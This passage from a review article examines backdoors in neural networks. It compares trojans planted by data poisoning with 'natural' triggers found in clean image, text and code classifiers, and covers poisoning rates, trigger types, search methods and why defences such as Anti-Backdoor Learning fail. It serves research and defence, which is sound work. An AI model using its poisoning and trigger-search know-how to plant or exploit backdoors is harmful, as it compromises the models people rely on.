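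The calculation only counts patterns, but a picture's influence on a neural network's training depends on how wrong the network currently is about it. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, a picture changes the weight of a pattern it contains in proportion to the label (1 for "frog") minus the predicted probability. This difference is 0.05 for a real frog that the model already recognises with 95% confidence. It is 0.98 for a truck with the white square and the label "frog", if the model gives it a 2% chance of being a frog, so the truck changes the weight about 20 times as much. The gap between natural and planted patterns may therefore be wider than the ratios imply. The calculation also treats patterns as independent and ignores the network's architecture and the randomness of training.

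### Poisoning rate and trigger type

Experiments with injected trojans can directly vary how much of the training data is poisoned. Wang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and BadNets, the standard patch-poisoning attack. The number of poisoned pictures below is calculated assuming the usual training set of 50,000.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
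|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 100% | 94.46% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 100% | 94.10% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% | 93.82% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 100% | 92.70% |

Using forty times as much poisoned data did not make the attack more successful, and it lowered clean accuracy by 1.76 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of clean examples. The attack's success rate was already as high as it could go at the lowest poisoning rate, so we can't tell from this experiment how few poisoned images would have been enough.

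A single poisoned example is provably enough to plant a trojan in a linear classifier or a two-layer ReLU network, with little effect on its ordinary task, even if the attacker knows little about the data. If the example also lies along a direction absent from the clean data, the linear classifier otherwise behaves as if it had been trained without the poison. The white square in the invented example has the same advantage, because no clean picture provides evidence against it. The proof does not extend to deep networks such as ResNet18.

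Like the dose, the trigger's appearance had little effect on the attack's success. Wang and colleagues tried patches from 3 × 3 to 20 × 20 pixels, covering 0.9% to 39% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and every one succeeded at least 99.98% of the time. A fixed patch, a patch that changed position and a colourful watermark all succeeded at least 99.99% of the time on three networks.

The rule the network had to learn made more difference. In the label-specific version of BadNets, the target depends on the picture's original class. On ResNet18, this attack succeeded 92.00% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 59.75% on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, whereas the single-target attack reached 100% and 99.07%. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a network that misclassifies the original picture will usually also output the wrong target. But ResNet18 classified 88.87% of clean ImageNet-10 pictures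 correctly, so these errors alone probably don't explain the 59.75% rate.

The likelihood-ratio example does not explain label-specific trojans. Suppose the attacker poisons all classes equally, adding a square to some images and relabeling each as the next class in the list. The square then occurs equally often with every label, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds nothing to any label's log-odds. To learn this trojan, the network has to learn combinations of clues, such as "truck with a square", rather than just add up separate clues, and the experiments show that it often can.

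Attacks tend to do worse when the poison is more restricted. The label-consistent attack uses only correctly labeled pictures. It alters pictures from the target class with adversarial perturbations, then stamps the trigger on them. It succeeded 98.98% of the time on NiN, a small convolutional network, and 98.41% on VGG16, but only 83.42% on ResNet18. Wang and colleagues also tested federated learning, where participants train copies of a network on their own data and combine the results. With four attackers among ten participants, the trojan worked 99.15% of the time on handwritten digits and 43.23% on CIFAR-10.

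Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) find in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that, surprisingly, a stronger trigger during training can help the defender. They analyse regularised generalised linear models, which add up weighted features and are trained with a penalty on large weights. The data come from bell-shaped clusters, and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. The attacker uses triggers of different strengths during training but always the same trigger in the later attack.

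A much simpler calculation shows one way this could happen. Let α be the strength of the training trigger and w the weight that the model gives it. Suppose training minimises (10 − αw)² + w², where the first term pushes the trigger's contribution, αw, towards 10 points and the second penalises large weights. The solution is w = 10α / (α² + 1), and an attack with a trigger of strength 1 then adds w points.

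| Training strength α | Learned weight w |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 |

When the training trigger is faint, a large weight on it brings too little benefit for the model to learn one. A very strong trigger works with a small weight, so the model responds only weakly to the ordinary trigger used in the attack. Wang and colleagues would not have seen this effect because their training and test triggers matched.

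### How fast networks learn the trigger

Networks often learn planted triggers before they learn the ordinary task. According to Wang and colleagues, the training loss on poisoned examples falls much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that Li, Lyu and colleagues published in 2021, uses this difference to keep the network from learning the trigger.

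The network may learn the trojan this quickly because the poisoned pictures all have the same square and the same label, so their effects on the network's weights add up. Ordinary frog pictures vary in colour and pose, so they push the weights in different directions. If this explanation is correct, a trojan with a more complicated rule than "square means frog" should take longer to learn.

Wang and colleagues tested this on label-specific BadNets. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet18 on four datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

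| Dataset | Single target, no defence | Single target, Anti-Backdoor Learning | Label-specific, no defence | Label-specific, Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.98% | 0.04% | 99.49% | 98.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1.66% | 92.00% | 83.48% |
| GTSRB | 99.84% | 0.93% | 97.40% | 93.93% |
| ImageNet-10 | 99.07% | 6.83% | 59.75% | 50.52% |

The defence almost eliminated the single-target trojans but had little effect on the label-specific ones, which still succeeded in 93.93% of attacks on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues explain that a label-specific trojan builds on the network's normal behaviour. The network must recognise the original class before it can map that class to the target, so it can't learn the trojan long before it learns the task.

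The defence also failed against some simple attacks. Single-target trojans in VGG16 still worked 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95.79% on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues suspect that VGG16 and NiN learn the trigger too slowly because they have less capacity. Across all the attacks they tried, Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered the average success rate from 93.34% to 68.60%. They were promoting a rival defence and ran this one with its default settings, so more careful settings might have narrowed the gap. Even so, the contrast within ResNet18 is large and consistent across datasets. Fast learning therefore seems to be a property of simple triggers in certain networks, not of injected trojans in general.

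Natural trojans are harder to study this way because the training set has no stamped examples whose loss could fall early. An experimenter could instead save copies of a clean network throughout training and check when a known natural trigger starts to work.

### Natural triggers that transfer

The main training evidence on natural trojans comes from testing whether different networks share them. If a trigger comes from the dataset, it should work on other networks that learned from the same data. Tao and colleagues tested this with eight clean CIFAR-10 networks from one online repository. They used 100 images to construct triggers that worked on VGG13, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet at once, to avoid triggers that exploited the quirks of one network. They then tried these triggers on the other five networks.

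The experiments used two patch triggers and two feature-space triggers. Feature-space triggers change the whole image, as a filter does. One trigger of each type was universal and made the network classify images of any class as cats (class 3). The other two were label-specific and made it classify dogs (class 5) as cats.

All four had very high success rates on the three source networks, measured on the whole test set. Most also succeeded more than 70% of the time on the networks not used to construct them. The universal feature-space trigger was weaker on ResNet34, DenseNet169 and Inception-v3, where it made the network classify about half the pictures as "cat". Tao and colleagues compare this with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

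That baseline is low because a network's predictions on damaged pictures are not spread evenly across all ten labels. Errors can concentrate on a few labels, as the "dominant labels" of universal perturbations show. A random patch of the same size would be a fairer comparison. Dogs and cats are also among the most similar-looking classes in CIFAR-10, so the task for the label-specific triggers was easier than, say, turning trucks into frogs. Still, neither point makes it likely that success above 70% on new networks is due to chance.

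In the 2024 conference version, Tao and colleagues also varied the training data. They trained three networks, each on a random 80% of CIFAR-10, constructed a patch trigger for each network and tested each trigger on all three.

| Trigger constructed on | Success on network 0 | Success on network 1 | Success on network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0 | 95.20% | 93.20% | 96.30% |
| Network 1 | 85.90% | 91.80% | 91.50% |
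| Network 2 | 81.60% | 80.90% | 93.10% |

On average, a trigger succeeded 93.4% of the time on its own network and 88.2% on the other two. The trigger from network 0 worked better on network 2 than on network 0. All three triggers consisted mostly of blue pixels, which looks like the natural texture in the invented example. Counting how often such blue areas appear in pictures of each class could test whether they are a natural texture.

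The three training sets overlapped heavily, though, because two random 80% samples share about 32,000 of their 40,000 pictures. The result shows that the vulnerability survives moderate changes to the data. Training on separate halves of the dataset would have been a stronger test of whether the vulnerability depends on particular pictures or on the kind of pictures that CIFAR-10 contains.

### Architecture and learning procedure

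To see how much a network's architecture matters, Tao and colleagues constructed triggers on two networks from each of three convolutional families, then tried them on networks inside and outside that family.

Triggers from ResNet18 and ResNet50 worked reasonably well on ResNet34 but less well on the shallow VGG11 and VGG13. The two patch triggers still worked well on some networks outside the ResNet family, including VGG19 and DenseNet121. Triggers from the VGG family succeeded often on other VGG networks but much less often elsewhere, except for the label-specific patch. The DenseNet family gave similar results.

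A trigger constructed on a varied set of architectures works on nearly every network tested. Tao and colleagues take this as further evidence that the dataset is the root cause, because all the networks learned from it. But the family tests also show that many natural triggers depend on architecture. Requiring a trigger to work on three different architectures selects for shared triggers, so the experiment can't show how common they are among all of a network's natural triggers.

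The contrast is sharper with a vision transformer, which splits an image into small squares and learns how they relate instead of sliding filters across the image. Tao and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and found that triggers from ResNet-50 rarely worked on it. Triggers from the transformer transferred better to ResNet-50. One that made the models classify dogs as cats succeeded 80.40% of the time on the transformer and 72.40% on ResNet-50.

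The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. Tao and colleagues think this difference explains the one-way transfer. It may also mean that there are two kinds of natural trojan: exaggerated class features that most architectures learn from the data, and patterns that only convolutional networks respond to. The second kind would depend as much on the architecture as on the dataset. This division is tentative because the comparison included only one transformer.

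Tao and colleagues then retrained ResNet18 from scratch, changing one training factor at a time and trying two settings for each. They tested the four triggers from the first transfer experiment on the retrained models. Clean accuracy stayed within 2% of the original.

| Factor | Default | Effect of changing it on the old triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (pictures per weight update) | 256 | Success fell by about 20% with 64 or 128 |
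| Number of epochs | 100 | Little |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.01 | Little |
| Weight decay (penalty on large weights) | 0.01 | Little |
| Optimiser (update rule) | SGD | Adam noticeably affected the universal patch |
| Schedule for the learning rate | Warm-up, then cosine decay | Affected the universal feature-space trigger |

Even with the smaller batches, the triggers succeeded at least about half the time. The small changes in the middle rows make it more likely that batch size has an effect of its own. The downloaded ResNet18 was one of the three source networks, so a retrained copy could resist the triggers better simply because it started from different random weights, but then the middle rows would probably show larger changes too. Tao and colleagues suggest that a different batch size changes which shared low-level features the network learns.

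These tests measure whether old triggers still work on a retrained network, so they would not detect new trojans. Training with smaller batches, for example, might remove one natural trojan but produce another. Researchers would have to search each retrained network from scratch to learn whether the training procedure affects the total number of trojans.

### What transfer shows about the dataset

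A natural trigger that transfers to five other networks cannot depend only on the first network's random starting weights. The 80% experiment and most of the retraining results support the same conclusion. Some cause must be common to these networks, and their training data are an obvious candidate.

However, the first eight networks were also all convolutional, came from the same repository and had learned to sort small photographs into the same ten classes. Any of these similarities could contribute to transfer, and the poor transfer from ResNet-50 to the vision transformer suggests that convolution sometimes does. The shared boundary directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found could also explain transfer. These directions could come from the data even if no one pattern is unusually common in a class.

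Changing the training data would give stronger evidence. An experimenter could remove a suspected pattern from the target class or add it equally to all classes, then retrain the model and see whether the natural trigger stops working. Poisoning experiments, which add a correlation instead of removing one, show that this is enough to create a trojan, but they can't show that natural trojans also arose from correlations.

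A negative result gives the dataset explanation some support. Attackers can inject trojans whose trigger slightly warps the lines in a picture, but Tao and colleagues mostly failed to find natural triggers of this type in clean networks. They argue that such warps do not occur in the real world, so a network cannot learn them from ordinary training data. Another possible explanation is that their search was worse at finding warps than patches.

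### Patterns already present in image datasets

Some image datasets already contain pictures that could serve as poison. Jeans, T-shirts and plastic bags appear in many ImageNet photographs of other things, as do glasses, wheels and chairs in Open Images. An automatic method can find such objects and the classes they appear with. An attacker can then take the photographs of a class that also show jeans, for example, and change their labels to the target class. Networks trained on these datasets behave like those trained on photographs staged for the purpose.

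The term "natural backdoor dataset" is easily misread. The photographs are unedited and the objects really were in the scene, but someone has relabelled the pictures, so the resulting trojan is injected. This work shows that an attacker may not need to edit pixels or stage photographs, but not that training on the original labels would have produced a trojan.

In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet, without changing its labels, for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. They used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. They then altered images along the directions given by the remaining patterns, which they call statistical adversaries, and found that trained networks' predictions shifted in the expected way. The effect was more targeted than that of generic image corruption and carried over to different architectures.

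This is better evidence about the dataset than transfer alone, because Mandal and colleagues constructed their patterns from the data without optimising them against any network, so no network's peculiarities could have shaped them. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, searched trained networks for triggers and then inferred a cause in the data. Mandal and colleagues' patterns still affected several architectures, which suggests that networks do pick up statistical links like the one in the frog example.

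These patterns may not qualify as trojans, though. Mandal and colleagues apparently found that the target label usually moved up into a network's top few answers but didn't consistently become the top answer. If so, the patterns don't meet the requirement that most altered inputs receive the target label, just as 4.6 points of evidence don't change the label of a truck picture with a lead of 6. Trigger inversion may produce stronger patterns by combining many such links, or by exploiting something in the network that the dataset's statistics don't reveal. One could compare the two kinds of pattern by measuring how much of an optimised natural trigger lies along the directions computed from the data.

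## Surveys of normally trained models

Tao and colleagues searched for natural trojans in 56 models that other people had trained and published: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse compiled programs. They report finding 315, with at least one in every model.

Tao and colleagues randomly picked 20 of the 36 ImageNet classifiers on PyTorch's official site and 20 of 32 CIFAR-10 classifiers from two popular online repositories. The 40 networks have 34 different architectures, so a flaw in one design can't explain the result. The researchers assumed the networks were clean based on their sources, but had no way to inspect the original training runs.

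### How the search works

Nobody knows in advance what form a natural trigger might take, so Tao and colleagues used injected attacks as a guide. They collected 20 types of attack from the literature, 11 for images and nine for text, and looked for natural triggers of the same types.

The search for image triggers used two templates. The first is the stamping formula, with a mask and pattern that may depend on the picture. It covers local changes such as patches, and also blends if the mask is faint and covers the whole picture. The second covers pervasive changes such as colour filters. An encoder network turns the picture into features, a small convolutional layer alters them, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. The search adjusts only the convolutional layer.

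The search for one trigger runs as follows.

1. Choose a target label and start with an arbitrary trigger.
2. Apply the trigger to a small set of clean pictures, usually 100 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for ImageNet.
3. Measure how far the network's answers are from the target label, and how much the trigger changes the pictures.
4. Adjust the trigger by gradient descent to reduce both, leaving the network's weights alone.
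5. Test the finished trigger on the whole test set, or on all test pictures of the victim class if the trigger is label-specific.

Steps 3 and 4 minimise the sum of two losses:

L(f(g(x)), y*) + λ · k · (d / β)^b

The first loss is small when the network f gives the target label y* to pictures altered by the trigger g. In the second, d is the size of the change, β is the largest size allowed, and λ, k and b are constants, with b greater than 1. With k = 1 and b = 10, for example, the penalty is 0.001 when d is half of β, 1 when d equals β, and about 6.2 when d is 20% over β. The search can therefore change the picture almost freely while the trigger is small, but is heavily penalized if the trigger exceeds the limit.

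Tao and colleagues first tried the search on networks with planted trojans. Most of the triggers it found looked like the planted ones. For two attacks, the triggers looked different but still had very high success rates, and Tao and colleagues counted these as recoveries too. That count may be too high, because a poisoned network may also have natural trojans, and these triggers could be among them.

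### Four classes of image trigger

Tao and colleagues group image triggers by the space in which they limit the change to the image and by which of three norms they use to measure its size. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, the L2 norm is the length of the change as a vector, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. For a change of (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4) to four pixels, these norms are 2, 0.5 and 0.4.

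Class I limits the number of changed pixels (L0), and Class II limits the overall length of the pixel change (L2). Class III limits the largest value in the mask (L∞), and so how strongly the trigger can cover any pixel. Class IV limits the L2 distance in feature space. The table gives success rates for the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with averages from Tao and colleagues and ranges taken from their results for individual networks.

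| Class | Trigger | Universal, average | Universal, lowest to highest network | Label-specific, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fixed patch | 88.31% | 75.89–95.54% | 94.52% |
| I | Patch that varies with the picture ("dynamic") | 83.58% | 59.10–97.96% | 89.22% |
| I | Pattern whose shape also varies ("input-aware") | 57.73% | 37.46–82.08% | 46.99% |
| I | Half of another picture ("composite") | 99.95% | 99.86–100% | 99.96% |
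| II | Image warping | 31.50% | 18.90–46.38% | 44.50% |
| II | Faint noise over the whole picture ("invisible") | 95.53% | 73.45–99.60% | 91.22% |
| III | Blended cartoon or noise | 86.39% | 61.34–99.91% | 94.67% |
| III | Simulated reflection | 79.72% | 60.47–91.89% | 83.92% |
| III | Faint stripes | 68.65% | 39.32–86.31% | 73.45% |
| IV | Colour filter | 67.99% | 29.51–94.41% | 68.31% |
| IV | Generated style, such as a sunrise | 89.78% | 74.12–98.08% | 96.64% |

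Fixed patches are the clearest case, working at least 75.89% of the time on every network across eight architecture families. Most detectors search for this kind of trigger.

Image warping is the clearest failure, with a success rate of 31.50%. That rate appears to cover "the whole test set", including the tenth of CIFAR-10's test pictures that already belong to the target class. If so, a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%, and the warping triggers changed the answer to the target on only about 24% of the other pictures.

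The classes do not predict how vulnerable a network is. Warping and invisible noise are both in Class II, yet their averages differ by 64 points. Two triggers in the same class also don't necessarily work the same way. The injected invisible attack hides a coded string in the picture, but the natural version only has to be a pervasive change of limited size, so it is very similar to a universal adversarial perturbation with a target label.

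Tao and colleagues made the frequency triggers mentioned earlier, which averaged 89.40%, by applying the stamping formula to a picture's frequencies and converting the result back into pixels. They used the same target label throughout. The triggers mostly changed high frequencies, which encode fine detail, and looked like raindrops or ripples on water.

### What counts as a natural trojan

A trigger counted as valid if it was no larger than the injected trigger of the same type. This sensibly avoids an arbitrary limit, but it makes the results depend on choices that attackers made for other reasons. An attacker who wants a reliable trojan may use a larger patch than necessary, which raises the limit for natural patches. The frequency trigger had no injected counterpart, so Tao and colleagues chose its limit of 0.05 themselves.

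The rule works worst for composite triggers, because the injected version covers half the picture and so the natural version may too. Tao and colleagues say that the near-perfect success rate is "not surprising" because replacing half of an image will probably change the classification. But their definition requires that a person would still give the altered picture its original label. If half of a cat picture now shows an aeroplane, a person could reasonably answer "cat", "aeroplane" or "both", so a network that answers "aeroplane" has hardly made a mistake. Composite triggers should not count as natural trojans without a test on human viewers, which Tao and colleagues did not run.

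The rule also limits size without setting a minimum success rate. The definition requires the trigger to work on most inputs, but Tao and colleagues give no figure for "most" when they report the 315. The count depends heavily on the threshold chosen. The CIFAR-10 results for universal triggers have 220 entries, one for each of 11 trigger types on 20 networks. The following totals show how many entries reach each threshold.

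| Minimum success rate | All 11 types (220 entries) | Without composite (200 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 185 | 165 |
| 80% | 118 | 98 |
| 90% | 84 | 64 |

Raising the success threshold from 50% to 90% and excluding composite triggers reduces the number of trojans counted by almost two-thirds. The claim that every network has at least one trojan depends much less on these choices, since each of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks still has a non-composite universal trigger that succeeds more than 90% of the time.

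### The effect of reporting the best result

For each entry in these results, Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target labels for universal triggers, or three to five random class pairs for label-specific ones, and reported the highest result. If five targets gave 92%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 48%, the entry would be 92%, although the average is 65%.

Their other results suggest that reporting maximums makes a real difference. In plots that include all the targets on CIFAR-10, label-specific patches generally do worse than universal ones, but in the table of maximums they do better, averaging 94.52% against 88.31%. For dynamic triggers, the median in the plots is around 70% for most networks, while the averages of the maximums are 83.58% and 89.22%. The frequency search failed altogether for two of five pairs of classes.

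The maximum is a fair measure of the danger from an attacker who only wants a network to fail in a predictable way, because that attacker can choose the easiest target. The typical result is more relevant when the attacker needs a specific error, such as making the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### What changed in the 2024 version

In the conference version, Tao and colleagues give the same CIFAR-10 averages but reduce the sample from 56 models to 54. They drop the two program-analysis models but still report 315 trojans, probably because the 315 never included those models. Both versions describe the 315 as covering "all the four classes", which are classes of image trigger, so the count may come from the 40 image classifiers alone. That would be about eight trojans per network, instead of the 5.6 from dividing by 56.

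The 2024 version also drops the 2022 version's claim that clean models are in many cases "even more vulnerable" than poisoned ones because natural triggers are smaller. The survey could not have shown this, since it counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than its injected counterpart. The 2024 version says only that clean models often have several trojans.

In both versions, Tao and colleagues say that most of the 20 injected attacks have natural counterparts. Ten of the 11 image attacks do, if composite triggers and some others with moderate success rates count. The evidence is weaker for the nine text attacks, because the researchers searched only for inserted words. Some of these attacks instead swap characters, replace words with synonyms or rephrase whole sentences. In 2024 the researchers left the other types to future work.

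### Language and program code

Searching for trigger words is difficult because gradient descent makes small adjustments, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. Tao and colleagues used two existing tools, PICCOLO and DBS, which avoid this problem by treating each trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three words, the search might start with weights of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and gradually move towards (0, 1, 0), which represents the second word alone.

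PICCOLO tested five models trained on IMDB film reviews, five trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and four that sort news articles into four topics. It needed only 40 example texts for the reviews and 80 for the news. Most triggers had at most ten words and worked more than 80% of the time. One word changed 84.78% of the answers of an IMDB model called ALBERT. On Rotten Tomatoes, four words changed more than 94% of the answers of three models. Triggers for the news models had two to six words and success rates above 90%.

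These are high rates for short triggers, but the condition about human judgement is again a problem. Adding "compelling refreshing refreshing" made the network classify negative reviews as positive. These words are praise, so they are real, if clumsy, evidence of a positive review. A person would probably still see that the review is negative, but the network's mistake is to give good evidence too much weight. The single word "tomatoes", which makes the network classify positive reviews as negative, is a better example of a trojan because it is no evidence of whether the film is good.

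For compiled programs, Tao and colleagues searched for triggers in a model that judges whether two pieces of code are similar and another that predicts a function's name. They report success rates above 80% with five added instructions but give no further details. In *PELICAN*, a fuller study of 15 models and five tasks, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) found triggers that caused misclassification in every model. They inserted the instructions without changing the program's behaviour, so the program should keep its original label. This makes code easier to test than pictures, where researchers have to guess how a human viewer would label the changed image. Chen and colleagues' work on language models for source code has the same advantage when the trigger is a variable name, because renaming a variable does not change what a program does.

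Large language models that write free text are much harder to survey. In a classifier with ten labels, an investigator can try all ten possible targets for a universal trigger, but a text generator has no short list of targets to try. Reese and colleagues conclude in the summary of the TrojAI report that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for these models, because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be as subtle as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The same obstacles apply to a search for natural trojans, so the results for small text classifiers are weak evidence of how common natural trojans are in large models.

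### Do natural trojans cause false alarms?

Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI evaluators, started with clean networks that most of the competing teams' detectors had misclassified as trojaned. They suspected that these networks contained natural vulnerabilities that looked like planted trojans.

They called a clean network a "natural vulnerability candidate" if no more than half of the teams' best detectors correctly judged it clean. Their counts for the programme's first 12 rounds of testing add up to 126 candidates among 1,730 clean networks, or 7.3%. The share was highest in Rounds 1 and 5, at 14%, and lowest in Round 11, with one candidate among 108 networks.

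The name is misleading, because a network became a candidate by setting off false alarms and nobody searched the candidates for triggers. The 7.3% figure therefore measures how often detectors wrongly flagged the same network, not how many clean networks contain natural trojans. It doesn't contradict Tao and colleagues' finding of at least one natural trojan in every model.

Reese and colleagues then asked what the candidates had in common. For each training setting, they compared the candidates with 10,000 random groups of the same number of networks. For example, suppose most of 16 candidates had a high learning rate. If hardly any random group of 16 was as unusual, the learning rate may be related to the false alarms. They flagged a setting if the candidates were more unusual than 95% of the random groups, so about one in 20 irrelevant settings would be flagged by chance.

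Two patterns appeared in several rounds, but not all. The candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. In Round 4, the strength of adversarial training was the only setting to pass the threshold. Candidates also came disproportionately from one dataset. In Round 5, half were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 available datasets.

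The dataset pattern fits the view that natural trojans come from the training data. But Reese and colleagues point out that the grocery reviews may differ from the other datasets in a way that makes detectors perform badly on any network trained on them. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results for adversarial training fit the hypothesis poorly. Tao and colleagues searched five ResNet50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. Patches still worked more than 70% of the time on the networks with weaker training. On the network with the strongest training, the patch had to be so large that it no longer counted, but that network's clean accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal one. Filter-like triggers worked 20% of the time at a training strength of 1 and 60% at a strength of 3, so stronger training did not consistently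 make them less effective.

In TrojAI, networks with strong adversarial training caused more false alarms, whereas they should have caused fewer if small natural patches were the main cause. The two studies used different networks and tasks, so this is only weak evidence that some detectors were reacting to other effects of adversarial training. For example, detectors that look for unusual statistics in a network's weights could react to such effects even when the network has no natural trigger.

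### Patch probes on traffic-sign networks

In a separate experiment, Reese and colleagues did search for triggers, using the Round 11 networks, which classify traffic signs placed on background scenes. Some of these networks had planted trojans, triggered by either a coloured polygon on the sign or a filter over the whole picture. The evaluators optimised patches for both clean and poisoned networks and compared the results.

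The evaluators placed patches of three sizes either in the top right corner of the background or on the sign itself. Background patches were 48, 32 or 16 pixels wide in a 256 × 256 pixel picture, covering 3.5%, 1.6% or 0.4% of it. Patches on the sign covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of the sign, and the smallest matched the planted polygons. The evaluators ran each attack five times from different random starting points.

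Large background patches had consistently high success rates, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Medium ones had slightly lower rates. The median success rate for small ones was typically below 20%, though a few networks were much more vulnerable. Small patches on the sign had higher success rates on average than small ones in the background.

Clean and poisoned networks gave similar results, except that only poisoned networks had small patches on signs that succeeded more than 80% of the time. Many of these patches recreated the planted trojan. Of the patches with this success rate that attacked a class the planted trigger was meant to affect, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Most of the recovered patches also looked similar to the planted trigger. One patch worked like a planted colour filter.

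After the evaluators removed patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and poisoned networks disappeared. They conclude that no remaining patch of the planted triggers' size and position succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. (Their concluding sentence describes the patches that *do* share a label with a planted trigger, but this contradicts the results before it and appears to be a slip.)

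To test whether the content of the patches mattered, they replaced the optimised patches with black squares, random noise and unfamiliar traffic signs. In the background, black and noisy patches had no effect at any size. On the sign, even a small black patch sometimes worked, perhaps because it hid part of the sign. Optimised patches did best throughout, so the networks were responding to particular patterns and not just to an obstruction, as one would expect of a natural trojan.

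This supports Tao and colleagues' claim that natural triggers exist, but not their claim about how strong those triggers are. Reese and colleagues consider planted triggers "effectively a different class of attack", while Tao and colleagues consider natural and planted triggers equally dangerous. Part of the disagreement comes from how the networks were tested. Many of the traffic-sign networks had been adversarially trained, and the smallest background patches covered less than half as much of the picture as the 0.9% patch that worked on VGG16. Reese and colleagues also chose the starting class at random and reported medians as well as maximums, while Tao and colleagues reported the best of several targets. A fair comparison would use the same patch size and reporting rule for both sets of networks.

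The experiment also doesn't settle whether natural trojans cause false alarms. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the programme's scores. But most of the detectors wrongly flagged only one clean network in Round 11, so there were hardly any widely shared false alarms that the patches could explain. Round 5, with 36 candidates, would have been a better test, though it would have required a search for trigger words instead of patches.

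### Scoring features instead of patches

Reese and colleagues also proposed a way to measure vulnerabilities that come from ordinary features of a picture, such as its lighting or the height from which an aircraft took it. The method compares a network's error rate on pictures of one class with and without a given feature. If the error rates are p and p′, on n and n′ pictures, the score is

S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

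where p* is the error rate for both groups together. Suppose a network misclassifies 40 of 200 pictures of military bases taken in the evening and 20 of 200 taken at noon. Then p = 0.2, p′ = 0.1 and p* = 0.15, and the score is 2.8. A network's overall score is the highest that any feature and class produce.

This is a standard test of whether two proportions differ. It needs no optimisation, so it avoids the question of whether the search created the weakness. But the score is an imperfect measure of danger, because it rises with the number of pictures even if the error rates stay the same. With 2,000 pictures in each group instead of 200, it would be 8.9. Taking the maximum over many features and classes also makes a high score by chance more likely.

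The method assumes that the features are independent of the class. That may be reasonable for the time of day, but it is doubtful for the evaluators' example of football pitches, which matter because they are more common near schools than on military bases. The score also counts errors of every kind. In the evening example, the network still gets 80% of the pictures right, and its mistakes could be spread over many labels. A natural trojan needs a change that sends most pictures to one label, so a high score would identify a feature worth investigating but would not show that it is a trojan.

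## Measurements inside networks with planted and natural trojans

If clean networks generally contain natural trojans, as Tao and colleagues report, an experiment that compares poisoned networks with clean ones compares two groups that both have trojans. A difference between the groups can show that poisoning leaves a trace, but not that planted and natural trojans work differently, because the trace may come from the mislabelled training pictures and because nobody activated a natural trojan during the measurements. A direct comparison would apply a natural trigger to one network and a planted trigger to another, and take the same measurement in both.

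### Activations of trojan neurons

Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger pushes many neurons into the positive range of ReLU, where the function is linear. To test this, they trained two ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, one clean and one with a trojan planted using TrojanNet, a training method that confines the trojan to known neurons. They recorded the sum Wx + b that each of these neurons computes before ReLU, in both networks, with and without the trigger. The sums moved into the positive range only in the poisoned network, and only when the trigger was present.

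The effect is easy to find in TrojanNet, but ordinary poisoning doesn't specify where in a network the trojan forms. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared activations in NiN and VGG16, and in four convolutional layers of ResNet18. Pictures with the trigger again produced clearly higher activations than clean pictures.

A neuron can also act linearly without high activation. If its sums on three stamped pictures are −2, −3 and −5, ReLU turns them all into 0, so the neuron acts linearly, as it would if all the sums were positive. It stops being linear only when some sums are positive and others negative. The plots support the claim for the trojan neurons, but the sums of other neurons may still change sign from one stamped picture to the next.

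A planted trojan also doesn't need a large shift in activations. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues acted as an attacker who controls the whole training procedure, and trained VGG16 with a penalty on the difference between a picture's internal features with and without the trigger. At four penalty strengths, the trojan still worked at least 99.91% of the time, and clean accuracy was between 88.72% and 90.06%.

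Wang and colleagues did not use a natural trigger in any of these measurements. They tested the clean ResNet18 with the trigger planted in the other network, and that trigger had no special effect on the clean network. To study a natural trigger, they would have needed a patch that the clean network responds to.

### Margins and shared directions

Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), in *Odyssey*, also looked for traces of poisoning in decision boundaries. They built a collection of 3,460 small image networks, roughly half of them clean. For the rest, they used 47 trigger patterns and poisoned 15–20% of the training data. Their "many-to-one" attacks give every class the same target label, "many-to-many" attacks give each class its own target, and "mixed" attacks combine the two and leave some labels unchanged.

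Edraki and colleagues estimated each network's average margin on clean validation images. For a flat boundary wᵀx + b = 0, the distance from an image x is |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), this is 20 / 5 = 4. Real boundaries curve, so they used DeepFool, an algorithm that replaces the boundaries with flat approximations, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The combined length of the steps is the estimated margin.

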